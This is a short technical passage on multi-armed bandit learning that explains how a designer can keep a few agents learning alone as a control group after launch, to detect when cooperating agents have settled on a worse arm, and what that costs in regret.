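A designer can continue testing after launch by keeping a few agents outside the system as a control group. In the two-arm example, if the designer operates ten agents and five of them learn alone, those five usually settle on arm A after about 2,700 rounds. If the cooperating agents are stuck on arm B, they earn 0.1 less per round. Over the next 200 rounds, the difference between the two groups' average rewards has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.1 is easy to detect. The comparison uses only rewards that the designer's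 own agents observed. However, each control agent has the higher regret of learning alone, about 115 instead of 31.
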